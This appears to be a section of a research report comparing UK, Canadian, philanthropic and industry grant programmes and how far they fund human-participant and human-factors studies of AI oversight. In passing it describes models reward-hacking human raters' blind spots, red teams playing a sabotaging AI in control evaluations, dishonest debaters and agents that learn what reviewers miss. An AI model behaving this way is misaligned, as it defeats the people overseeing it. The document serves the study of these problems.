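The UK institute's own staff and their close collaborators ran most of its experiments on persuasion, companionship and advice. Psychologists elsewhere usually need a grant if they want the institute to pay for their research. It has offered three kinds: the Systemic AI Safety Grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project. The calls for applications indicate what officials hoped to fund, but the lists of awards can look different, because a funder may invite psychologists to apply and then receive few good proposals from them.

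| Programme | Applications | Shortlisted | Awards | Size of each award | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Over 300 | 82 | 20 | Up to £200,000 | £4m at most |
| Challenge Fund | Not published | Not published | Not published | £50,000 to £200,000 | £5m on offer |
| Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 | 101 | 60 | Usually £50,000 to £1m | £27m available |

### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

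The UK AI Security Institute announced its first grant programme at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and named the 20 winning projects in April 2025. The grants were meant to help society cope with AI failures in hospitals, banks, transport networks and other places that depend on AI. The institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the winners and describes the selection process. More than 150 outside reviewers drew up the shortlist, and an expert panel assessed it before the institute made the final selection.

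Innovate UK, which supports business research, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council ran the assessment. Neither public body is the usual British funder of psychology or sociology. Their role may have favoured technical proposals, although several social scientists won grants.

The institute published each project's title, leaders and organisations, but not its abstract or the amount it received. The classification below therefore relies mainly on the titles, the leaders' fields and the institute's short summary of the themes. "No sign" means that nothing in this information suggests that the project recruits participants.

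| Project and first-named leader | Leader's field | Participants | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that operate computers (Bibi) | Computing or engineering | No sign | AI behaviour and security |
| Agents in games (Miceli-Barone) | Computing or engineering | No sign | AI behaviour and security |
| Cooperation among AI agents (Du) | Computing or engineering | No sign | AI behaviour and security |
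| Agents in telecoms (Zaidi) | Computing or engineering | No sign | AI behaviour and security |
| Confidential use of models (Kogias) | Computing or engineering | No sign | AI behaviour and security |
| Synthetic data for driverless vehicles (Lu) | Computing or engineering | No sign | AI behaviour and security |
| AI and hard choices (Hawes, with Chang) | Robotics and philosophy | No sign | AI behaviour and security |
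| Disinformation during security incidents (Babuta) | Security policy | Unclear | Effects on people |
| Tools for checking information (Bronstein) | Computing or engineering | Unclear | Effects on people |
| AI in wearable devices (McGill) | Human-computer interaction | Unclear | Effects on people |
| Locating people from images (Ehsan) | Computing or engineering | Unclear | Effects on people |
| Skills for working with AI (Bentley) | Education | Probable | Use and supervision of AI |
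| AI risk in the workplace (Neff) | Sociology | Probable | Use and supervision of AI |
| AI in local government (Sheil) | Computing or engineering | Probable | Use and supervision of AI |
| Learning from AI incidents (Macrae) | Organisational psychology | Unclear | Use and supervision of AI |
| Language models in clinics (Shuaib) | Clinical science | Unclear | Use and supervision of AI |
| Guide to investment (Serb) | Computing or engineering | Unclear | Unclear |
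| Resilience and accountability in AI (Liza) | Computing or engineering | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI in judicial decisions (Keers) | Law and technology | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI in high-hazard industries (Thomson) | Industrial safety | Unclear | Unclear |

Eleven of the 20 first-named project leaders work in computing or engineering, not counting those leading the robotics and human-computer interaction projects. Carl Macrae, an organisational psychologist at Nottingham, is the clearest case of a behavioural scientist leading a project. Three projects probably involve human participants, and another ten might. Seven projects mainly concern AI systems, five concern how people or organisations use and supervise them, and four concern harm to the public. The remaining four have titles too vague to classify.

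The local government project shows why participants are hard to count. The Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Advancing ethically informed socio-technical safety of AI systems in the public sector* describes plans to review official guidance on AI, find out whether local authorities know about it, and study how they use language models in urban planning. The researchers would presumably have to interview or survey officials, which would be human-participant research but would not measure how well the officials judge a model's answers.

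The project on hard choices is a different kind of borderline case because it applies an account of human decisions to the design of AI, which does not require recruiting participants. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* explains the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. Two job candidates with different strengths might be an example. In the clinical project, "oversight" could refer to doctors who check a model's output or to software that monitors it.

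Bentley's project seems closest to human-factors research. Its partners include a maritime company and a robotics company, and the institute appears to have summarised it as a study of how automation affects operators' skills. Human-factors researchers have studied this problem for decades, because people who rarely do a task by hand may be unable to take over when the machine fails. The high-hazard project could also count as human-factors research, since the research centre of Britain's workplace safety regulator leads it.

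These awards suggest that government money pays for more than measurements of a few security threats. However, the institute designed the programme before ministers changed the institute's name and narrowed its public purpose. Even at the maximum award, the five projects on the use and supervision of AI would have cost only £1 million in total.

### The Challenge Fund

The institute opened the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the renaming, and the fund's stated priorities were closer to the new name. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* described a £5 million programme focused on AI misuse and on protecting critical systems from failure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page gives cyberattacks as an example and mentions attackers who try to get around a model's safeguards.

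The UK government's *AISI Challenge Fund* listing opened the fund to researchers at universities and non-profit organisations in any country, and the institute welcomed proposals outside its priority areas, so psychologists could apply. The institute named the kinds of attack that interested it but did not single out any behavioural discipline.

The payment terms were also awkward for trials with people. The institute paid monthly in arrears, after researchers reported on agreed milestones, and paid in advance only in exceptional cases. Researchers running a large trial have to pay for recruitment and participants early on. A university can usually cover those costs until the grant arrives, but a small non-profit might not be able to.

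The Challenge Fund, which closed on 1 August 2025, is evidence of the institute's priorities that year, but the institute does not appear to have published a list of awards. The official notice (UK government, 2025), last edited that October, marks the opportunity as closed. By the standard definition, that status can mean that the department is still considering applicants or that it received no suitable offers, so it does not show whether anyone won a grant. If the institute spent the full £5 million, it could have funded 25 projects at the maximum grant size or 100 at the minimum.

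### What the Alignment Project wanted from cognitive scientists

The Alignment Project, which opened on 30 July 2025, was much larger and gave behavioural scientists a more prominent place. The UK government offered grants of up to £1 million to researchers in fields "from computer sciences to cognitive science". The project started with £15 million, or about $20 million at the exchange rate OpenAI later used for its own contribution. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent on technical alignment and oversight the year before.

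The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* says the programme aims to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security and to design systems that do not attempt such actions. The institute divided the research questions by discipline so that specialists could easily find those in their own field.

UK AISI's cognitive-science area covers ways to train a model well using judgments from people who know less than it does. For example, people may have to choose between two computer programs without being able to tell from reading them whether either one works, and the model then learns from their choices. The area builds on the 2019 case for involving social scientists.

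Its first concern is systematic error, meaning mistakes that judges tend to make in the same direction. Suppose each judge has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the better of two answers, independently of the others. A majority of 101 judges would then be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if a confident tone misleads people and each judge has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority would be wrong about 98 per cent of the time, and adding judges would make it wrong more often. UK AISI lists limited attention, cognitive bias, faulty reasoning and moral blind spots among the possible causes of systematic error.

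One proposed remedy is to give more weight to confident judgements. If one judge is 90 per cent sure that answer A is better, and two others are each 60 per cent sure that answer B is better, a simple vote selects B. But if their confidence is accurate and their errors are independent, the first judgement gives odds of 9 to 1 for A, and the other two together give odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, for B. The combined odds are 9 ÷ 2.25, or 4 to 1, for A.

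The calculation fails if the first judge is overconfident. If that judge is right only 60 per cent of the time when claiming to be 90 per cent sure, B is the better choice. Researchers could therefore give less weight to a judge's uncertain choices, or to judges whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy. To test either method, researchers need questions with known answers so that they can compare judges' confidence with their accuracy.

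UK AISI also wants to know whether judges do better if they discuss an answer before rating it. Discussion lets someone who has noticed an error warn the others, but it can let a persuasive person spread a mistake. A related question is how long judges should spend on each answer, since more time per answer means fewer ratings to train on. In theory, people should decide quickly on both very easy and very hard questions, because further thought is unlikely to help with either. Researchers could test whether people do this when they judge AI.

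Judges may have help from weaker AI systems, which creates a risk of overreliance. UK AISI defines overreliance relative to the best possible use of that help. If a judge is right 60 per cent of the time, the assistant is right 80 per cent of the time, and the judge can't tell when the assistant is wrong, the judge should always follow it. Always following it would be overreliance only if the judge could have recognised some of its errors.

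Other proposed studies examine what judges ask a model and which cues they use to decide whether to trust it. People can sometimes tell a reliable expert from an unreliable one by tone or confidence without understanding the subject. It is uncertain whether AI gives similar signals, especially since developers can train a model to sound confident.

A second group of projects would test debate and other supervision methods on people. In OpenAI's 2020 human experiments, dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Researchers proposed cross-examination to address the ambiguity. With AI debaters, the opponent could question a saved copy of the model from earlier in the debate, before changing its answers would have helped it win. People cannot return to an earlier state of mind, so human experiments can only approximate this method.

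Prover-estimator debate, a theoretical proposal from 2025, is meant to deal with hard-to-find flaws. UK AISI wanted studies that would try it with human participants and test whether small changes in what people see lead to large changes in the outcome. In some of these studies, people would stand in for AI systems that can't yet carry out the method, so the research would not always be about human judgement.

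The area also invites research on how well people can audit the work of AI systems, with or without help from other AI.

This is the best evidence in any of the government calls that officials want human participants for more than measuring particular threats. The proposed experiments do not depend on a weapon, a crime or an election. Their results could apply to people judging medical answers as well as people judging computer code, and the questions about confidence, attention and group decisions come from psychology. The institute has a security purpose, since it wants people to keep control of capable AI, but a programme on human judgement in general can give psychologists research questions that a biology uplift trial does not.

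### From 800 applications to 60 awards

Researchers had six weeks to submit a first proposal, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. That is a short time for a psychologist new to alignment. The institute still received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (February 2026). It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants.

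In the Alignment Project, at most 7.5 per cent of applicants succeeded, but about 59 per cent of those shortlisted did. The systemic grants funded 24 per cent of shortlisted proposals. Most Alignment Project rejections therefore came at the first stage, before applicants had the institute's help. A cognitive scientist with a good experiment but a poor grasp of alignment might have been rejected at that point. The institute has not published application figures by discipline, so outsiders cannot tell whether psychologists did worse than computer scientists or applied less often.

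The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* adds that the winning projects came from eight countries and puts the available funding at £27 million. The original backers included the UK and Canadian governments' research bodies, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that also runs separate programmes. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian institute and others joined later.

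In February, the UK AI Security Institute described £27 million as available and promised a second round, so some of the money could have been for later projects. By August, the institute stated on its *The Alignment Project* page that over £27 million had gone to more than 60 projects in the first round. Both figures are minimums, so dividing £27 million by 60 would not give the average grant. It is also unclear whether the total counts the computing credits from Amazon, worth up to £5 million, that were part of the launch offer. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so a discipline's share of the money could be very different from its share of the projects.

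OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that the money would fund more of the proposals that reviewers had already vetted in the current round, which supports the August account that the whole fund went to the first round. It also says its grant did not influence the selection process. Companies could still influence the choice of topics less directly, since a public body that relies on their contributions has a reason to keep them interested.

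The programme's advisers came mostly from computer science and AI safety, but the UK AI Security Institute also lists Marcelo Mattar, an assistant professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. His inclusion suggests that the institute wanted advice from his field. The advisers guided the programme's direction, but their academic positions do not show which applicants won funding.

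### The projects that can be identified

The institute's announcement refers readers to a separate list of awardees and describes only three projects. Institutions connected with the awardees have described six more in enough detail to classify at least roughly.

| Project | Lead field | Participants | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero's Scientist AI | AI research | No sign | How to build a model whose reasoning people can inspect |
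| Mechanism and information design (Bergemann and Morris) | Economics | No sign | Which rules and incentives would keep AI safe |
| Precision optimisation (Silverstein and Ganguli) | Physics | No sign | How to make training more predictable |
| Emergent misalignment (Kong) | Statistics | No sign | How to correct bad behaviour after release |
| Rare failures (Jiang) | Statistics | No sign | How to measure errors that ordinary tests miss |
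| *A Mathematical Model of Misalignment* (Van Roy) | Engineering | No sign | How training produces dangerous goals |
| *(Mis)aligned Preferences* (Duchi) | Statistics | Unclear | What data would reflect people's honest preferences |
| *Designing Human-AI Interactions* (Smolin and Dworczak) | Economics | Unclear | Misalignment, robustness and trust |
| Test awareness (Abdelnabi and colleagues) | AI research | No sign | Whether models detect that someone is testing them |

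None of the nine has a psychologist or cognitive scientist as its named leader, and none clearly recruits participants, though two might. Both deal with people's relations to AI. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes Duchi's project as a study of the data that AI agents need to reflect honest human preferences. The researchers could collect such data from people, use existing datasets, or work out mathematically what the data must contain. The Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) gives little beyond the project's title. Economists often study trust with equations, but some run experiments.

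Scientist AI is also a borderline case, because it is relevant to human oversight but its announcement does not mention an experiment with participants. LawZero, the non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wants one part of the system to propose explanations in ordinary language and another part to check them. This may make the system easier for people to supervise, but showing that it does would take such an experiment.

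The institute says that the 60 projects span fields including cognitive science, mathematics and economics, so some of the other 51 are probably in cognitive science. Nine projects are also too few for the lack of psychologists among them to mean much. If cognitive scientists led six of the 60 projects, a random draw of nine would include none of those six about 36 per cent of the time. If they led 12, the chance of drawing none would still be 11 per cent. The nine are not a random sample either, because the institute chose three to illustrate its range and the winners' institutions decided whether to publicise the rest.

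A count of project leaders would also miss many behavioural scientists. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) reports that its grant on test awareness will pay five full-time researchers for two years. A psychologist could hold such a post on somebody else's grant. Settling the question would require the abstracts, staff lists and budgets of all 60 projects, and evidence of whether each needed ethical approval to recruit people.

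### Canada's share, and its own grants

More is known about the amounts in Canada. Its contribution to the Alignment Project came through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which manages a research programme for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects would each receive up to C$165,000 a year. Amii (2026), the Alberta research institute where two of the recipients, Kong and Jiang, are fellows, confirmed that each of them would get the full amount for a year, with the option of a second. Both are statisticians who plan to work on models. The other two recipients are at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto.

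Canada also funds AI safety research separately. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database lists a C$27 million agreement to support Canada's AI safety institute from November 2024 to March 2029. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) reports that the CIFAR programme's first ten grants were worth C$100,000 each and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers per project. The grants totalled C$1 million, less than 4 per cent of the agreement's value.

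The Canadian government has funded a project, listed by CIFAR, on the reliability of information and people's understanding of AI. Its team of seven includes the behavioural scientists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand of Cornell, who are known for experiments on why people believe misinformation. Rand also worked on the UK institute's large study of political persuasion. The project is a clearer case of public money going to behavioural researchers than any of the nine identified Alignment Project awards, although it concerns AI's effects on users rather than people's ability to supervise AI.

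### The promised second round

In February 2026 the UK institute said applications for the Alignment Project's next round would open that summer, and its research page still gave that timing in mid-March. By 13 August the institute had stated on the programme's site that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It still expected to offer other academic grants and referred applicants to its main grants page for any new calls.

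The institute gave no reason for the change. If the first round used all £27 million, a second would have needed new money from governments or companies. The government had also abolished the institute's parent department in July, which could have delayed decisions.

The delay matters most to people new to the subject. A research group that missed the six-week window in 2025, or failed at the first stage, could have spent the following year preparing a better experiment on debate or overreliance. The cognitive-science agenda can still guide such work, but by August 2026 there was no longer an open call for applications under it.

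## Philanthropic and company-backed grant calls

Foundations and AI companies also pay for research on people and AI, and some invited proposals before the UK institute opened its first grant programme in May 2024. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was one of the earliest.

### Trials and polls in a 2023 call

Open Philanthropy opened two grant calls on 10 November 2023. Cotra (2023), who announced them, wrote that some experts expected AI to outperform professionals at virtually all tasks within decades, while others thought people had overstated its abilities. One call would fund benchmarks of AI agents. The other, *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*, was open to many other kinds of research that might help settle the disagreement.

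The first project on Open Philanthropy's list of ideas was a randomized controlled trial of whether language models make people more productive. It gave two examples. In one, programmers with GitHub's coding assistant wrote a web server in about one hour, compared with about two hours for those without it. In the other, consultants with GPT-4 did many tasks faster and better than consultants without it, but did some tasks worse.

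Open Philanthropy also wanted interviews with people who deploy AI agents at work. It asked for randomly sampled polls of the public as well, because it had seen only informal surveys. Five of its eight suggestions would involve collecting data directly from people, and a sixth, a collection of case studies, might too.

Open Philanthropy accepted applications from anyone in any discipline, and the trials it suggested had nothing to do with weapons or crime. But it mainly wanted to predict what AI would be able to do, and none of its suggestions dealt with how well people supervise AI. A human-factors researcher could have proposed a study of supervision but had no sign that the funder wanted one.

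The broader call, which asked for trials and polls, also led to far less spending than its companion. Open Philanthropy closed it in May 2024 after making $2 million in grants, compared with $25 million through the benchmark call. It had warned that it was more likely to reject proposals under the broader call, because they would vary more in how well they served its priorities. The small total may reflect the quality of the proposals as much as Open Philanthropy's interest in studying people.

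When Open Philanthropy closed the call, it mentioned only one of the awards, for a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects. The panel's members are participants because they answer questions for a study, but the study uses their judgement to learn about AI.

Philanthropic funders were already supporting surveys by about early 2024. The ARM Fund, which launched in December 2023 to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, listed grants that its team had earlier recommended for the Long-Term Future Fund, another philanthropic fund. One gave Noemi Dreksler of the Centre for the Governance of AI $231,608 over two years to survey experts and the public on AI governance and forecasting. The list gives no dates, but the ARM Fund published it before making its own grants, which it hoped to begin in early 2024. A survey grant in 2025 or 2026 would therefore not be evidence of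 a new interest in human participants.

### The AI Safety Fund's calls

The AI Safety Fund mixes company and philanthropic money. It began in October 2023 with more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. The company backers are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded the Forum. The philanthropic backers are Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Forum does not say how much each group gave, so the fund's awards should be counted separately from company grants and philanthropic grants.

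The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, the companies' industry body, then took over. The fund had told applicants that it was independent of its backers and that they could criticise those backers and still receive a grant. That assurance is less convincing now that the industry body manages the remaining money.

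The AI Safety Fund chose which researchers to approach for its first round, in 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes the round's subject as new ways to evaluate frontier models, including red teaming and benchmarks, and does not mention trials with people. The fund planned to prioritise technical research in its later, open calls.

Two of those calls opened on 18 November 2024, and both asked for uplift studies. The AI Safety Fund's *Cybersecurity AI Research* (2024) asked for participants representative of people with relevant skills, and for strong comparison groups. It suggested comparing AI with ordinary software tools, internet access or expert coaching. Expert coaching is an unusual comparison. The biology and cyber trials of 2025 compared AI with the internet or with no AI, so they could not show whether a chatbot helps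 a novice as much as a human teacher does.

The fund also asked for tests of social engineering and phishing, developed with experts in psychology and behavioural science. It therefore named the disciplines as well as the method, which a call for uplift studies need not do. However, these experts would be helping to measure only one kind of attack, and they might just advise on a test that has no human participants.

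The AI Safety Fund's *Biosecurity AI Research* (2024) lists uplift studies alongside benchmarks under three of its six topics, all concerned with biological misuse. The fund did not ask for behavioural scientists.

A month later, the AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024) came closer to human factors. One of its aims was to find ways of "enhancing human capabilities to maintain effective oversight of AI systems". The fund did not suggest any experiments with people, and most of the call concerned software, such as systems for identifying agents and detecting tampering. An applicant could have proposed a tool to help human supervisors without testing whether it helped them.

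Projects under the first two calls could cost $350,000 to $600,000, and those under the third up to $500,000. All had to finish within a year. These terms are adequate for some trials but not others. A cyber study might need 290 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a rise in success from 20 to 30 per cent. If each person worked for eight hours at $50 an hour, participants would cost $232,000. At $150 an hour, the rate METR paid experienced developers in its first trial, they would cost $696,000, which is over the limit under any of the calls even without staff or software. The Active Site biology trial would have exceeded the limits on both cost and time.

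### The Nemesys award and the rest of its cohort

In December 2025 the AI Safety Fund's managers named 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, that together had received over $5 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists only the organisations and project titles, so the classification here is rough.

| Recipient | Subject | Participants | Main question |
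|---|---|---|---|
| Nemesys Insights | Benchmark and human uplift study for industrial control systems | Yes | What AI adds to people's skills |
| Morgan State University | Performance in cybersecurity work with and without AI | Yes | What AI adds to people's skills |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents | Unclear | Supervision of AI |
| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by agents | No sign | Supervision of AI, by software |
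| FAR.AI | Gap between models' safety and attackers' abilities | No sign | AI behaviour and security |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cyber risks from agents that use computers | No sign | AI behaviour and security |
| University of Toronto | Sanctions among AI agents | No sign | AI behaviour and security |
| SecureBio | Agents' ability to do tasks that enable large-scale harm | No sign | AI behaviour and security |
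| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments | No sign | AI behaviour and security |
| Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity | No sign | AI behaviour and security |
| California Institute of Technology | Detection of biological threats | No sign | Defence against biological threats |

Industrial control systems are computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps in a waterworks or turbines in a power station. An attack on them can damage machinery or cut off supplies. The Nemesys title combines a benchmark for models with a study of people. If the two use similar tasks, researchers could check whether a model that scores well on the benchmark also helps people more. If the results differed widely, developers would have reason not to rely on the benchmark alone. The Forum did not announce how many people would take part, whether they would be novices, or whether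 they would attack a system or defend one.

Morgan State's project may be closer to human factors, because it compares how well people do a technical job with and without AI. "Cybersecurity operations" usually means defensive work, such as monitoring a network for intruders. The study could measure only speed and accuracy, or it could also examine whether analysts notice when the AI is wrong, which would be oversight research. The title does not show which the university planned.

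None of the 11 titles mentions phishing, social engineering or psychology, although the fund had asked for work on these topics with behavioural scientists. The announcement does not make clear what disciplines the project leaders come from, or whether anyone on the 11 teams has behavioural training.

The average award was at least $455,000. If the two projects with participants each received between $350,000 and $600,000, their combined funding was $0.7 million to $1.2 million, or roughly 14 to 24 per cent of $5 million. Some of Nemesys's award would have gone to the benchmark.

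Two awards out of 11 are also too few to establish a trend. If one in ten of the fund's grants went to studies with participants over the long run, a cohort of 11 would still include at least two such studies about 30 per cent of the time. The first round is a poor comparison because the fund approached those grantees itself and chose later ones from open applications.

The fund has also supported benchmarks outside this cohort. In *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the Frontier Model Forum asked whether frontier models could enable malicious people to do dangerous virology. One project it had supported in response was the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from SecureBio. A benchmark can show that a model knows the answers, but the Forum's question also covered what someone could do with them. The Forum also helped pay for the Active Site trial, so the 2025 cohort is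 not a full record of its spending on human studies.

### Human error in a $40 million call

Open Philanthropy's next calls were much larger. In early 2025 it planned to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research, with more available if the proposals were good enough, according to *A Call for AI Safety Research*. It welcomed people who had barely thought about the subject, and it asked for only a 300-word expression of interest by 15 April.

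Open Philanthropy (2025) described 21 research areas and starred its favourites. It did not star "reward hacking of human oversight", in which a model trained on people's ratings learns to make errors that the raters overlook. For this area, it cited research in which raters had missed many errors in models' writing, some of them critical, and preliminary evidence that training can teach models to exploit such blind spots.

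To study this, researchers could ask people to rate answers whose quality the researchers already know. They could then train a model on those ratings and check whether its scores rise faster than the quality of its answers. Open Philanthropy required that the mistakes come from people, not just from software trained to imitate their ratings. It also preferred projects in which a model exploits the mistakes over projects that only document them. A psychologist studying why people overlook errors would therefore have had a stronger application with a partner who could train models.

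Open Philanthropy also suggested research with human participants in control evaluations, a starred area that it was especially keen to fund. In a control evaluation, one team designs safeguards for an AI that may be trying to cause harm. A second team plays the AI and tries to sabotage the work without the first team catching it. One suggested project was to test how well human auditing works as a safeguard. Researchers could, for example, plant sabotage in computer code and measure how much of it recruited programmers find. This would be oversight research on people, but most of the other ideas suggested for the area concerned models.

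Another area, "black-box LLM 'psychology'", covered the behaviour of models. Open Philanthropy hoped researchers could learn to judge an AI's trustworthiness as reliably as people judge one another's. A psychologist might be well suited to this work, but a grant for it would support psychology without requiring human participants.

### Novice trials in the call on capabilities

Open Philanthropy's other 2025 call, published as Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, was mainly for difficult benchmarks of AI agents. It offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million and took applications until 1 April. The maximum was more than eight times the AI Safety Fund's limit and enough to cover a trial as expensive as Active Site's.

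Among many smaller ideas, Open Philanthropy's call included "RCTs and human uplift studies for human novices". It also sought standards for conducting uplift studies, which could improve trials that other funders pay for. It encouraged applicants to compare agents with professionals and novices who had suitable tools, incentives, time and training. These people would also be study participants, but their results would provide a comparison for the agents rather than measure whether AI helped them.

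| Call | Studies of people it suggested | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, real-world impacts, November 2023 | RCTs on productivity, polls, interviews, expert surveys | $2 million in grants |
| AI Safety Fund, first round, 2024 | None in the announcement | Part of a fund of over $10 million |
| AI Safety Fund, cybersecurity, November 2024 | Uplift studies | $350,000 to $600,000 per project |
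| AI Safety Fund, biosecurity, November 2024 | Uplift studies | $350,000 to $600,000 per project |
| AI Safety Fund, AI agents, December 2024 | None, though it sought ways to improve human oversight | Up to $500,000 per project |
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety, early 2025 | Tests of human auditing, studies of raters' errors | About $40 million planned |
| Open Philanthropy, capability evaluations, early 2025 | RCTs and uplift studies with novices, human baselines | $200,000 to $5 million per grant |

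Readers cannot tell from the calls how many of the resulting grants paid for studies with people, or how many of the grants Open Philanthropy has made under its new name, Coefficient Giving, did so. A single $5 million grant for an uplift trial would exceed the total Open Philanthropy awarded through its 2023 call on real-world impacts, while a dozen small grants for benchmarks might involve no participants.

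The calls are only part of private funding. Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, also run grant programmes. AI companies have offered grants for research on mental health. These should be counted separately from philanthropy, because a company has a commercial interest in findings about its users' mental health.

### Why these funders prefer technical work

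Researchers can reuse a benchmark on new models, but a trial with people requires recruiting again for each one. Coefficient Giving points out that the UK and US institutes had already used benchmarks from its 2023 programme to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

A funder's choice of risks also affects which research it pays for. Open Philanthropy was most worried about agents that pursue their own goals, automate dangerous research or speed up AI development beyond people's ability to manage it. An agent that works almost alone has no novice user whose performance researchers could measure. A funder that thinks most of the danger comes from such systems can reasonably spend most of its money on testing them.

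Open Philanthropy also expected some failures, such as misunderstandings and honest mistakes, to become rarer as models became more capable. It preferred to fund work on models that competently break rules in pursuit of a goal. This is a good reason not to fund studies that only list a chatbot's mistakes, but it doesn't apply to research on the limits of the people who check a model's work. Those limits may matter more as the work becomes longer and harder to follow.

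The Frontier Model Forum has a narrower aim and plans to spend the rest of the AI Safety Fund on small, well-defined projects that address urgent obstacles. These criteria allow for an uplift trial on one threat but exclude a five-year programme on how people supervise AI systems.

### The case for funding human factors more broadly

The main argument for spending more on human factors is that the safety of a supervised system depends on its supervisors as well as on the AI. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to a company's software each day and one of them is dangerous. If human reviewers miss half the dangerous changes, one gets through every two days on average. If better training, tools or working hours reduced the share they miss to 10 per cent, one would get through every ten days. Without these improvements, the company would need an agent that makes dangerous changes a fifth as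 often to get the same result.

The calculation assumes that reviewers are equally likely to catch any dangerous change. An agent that has learned what its reviewers overlook could make only those changes, and the average detection rate would then overstate how often reviewers catch them. This is a good reason to prefer, as Open Philanthropy does, studies in which models exploit human errors. But researchers also need to know which errors people make and whether training people or improving the display can prevent them, and they can learn much of that without training a model.

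Such findings might also stay useful for longer than an uplift estimate, because people's attention and memory will not change when a developer releases a new model, although the material they review may. Research on fatigue among people who monitor code could still apply to newer agents, whereas an estimate of how much one chatbot helps a novice virologist may not.

Companies that use automated monitors would still need people to decide when to trust them and what to do when they raise an alarm, which is a familiar problem in human factors. A funder could object that money spent on human reviewers would be wasted because software will soon do most of the checking, and Apollo Research's award for automated monitors is consistent with that expectation. This objection is more convincing for routine checks than for decisions such as whether to shut down an important system.

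The case for new money from AI safety funders is stronger for research on supervising advanced AI than for human-factors research as a whole. Public research councils, hospitals and transport companies already pay for human-factors research, which is a persuasive argument that AI safety funders can do more good elsewhere than by funding general studies of workload or automation. The argument is less persuasive for questions specific to advanced AI, such as whether people can detect deliberate sabotage by a capable agent, because pilots and nurses do not normally have to suspect their equipment of deceiving them.

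Changing grant terms would also help. The AI Safety Fund assessed applicants to its cybersecurity call on their record in AI safety and cybersecurity. It was open to teams without such a record if their project was promising and well defined, and suggested that they name expert advisers. A group that had spent 20 years studying control-room operators would have had to apply as a newcomer and finish the work within a year.
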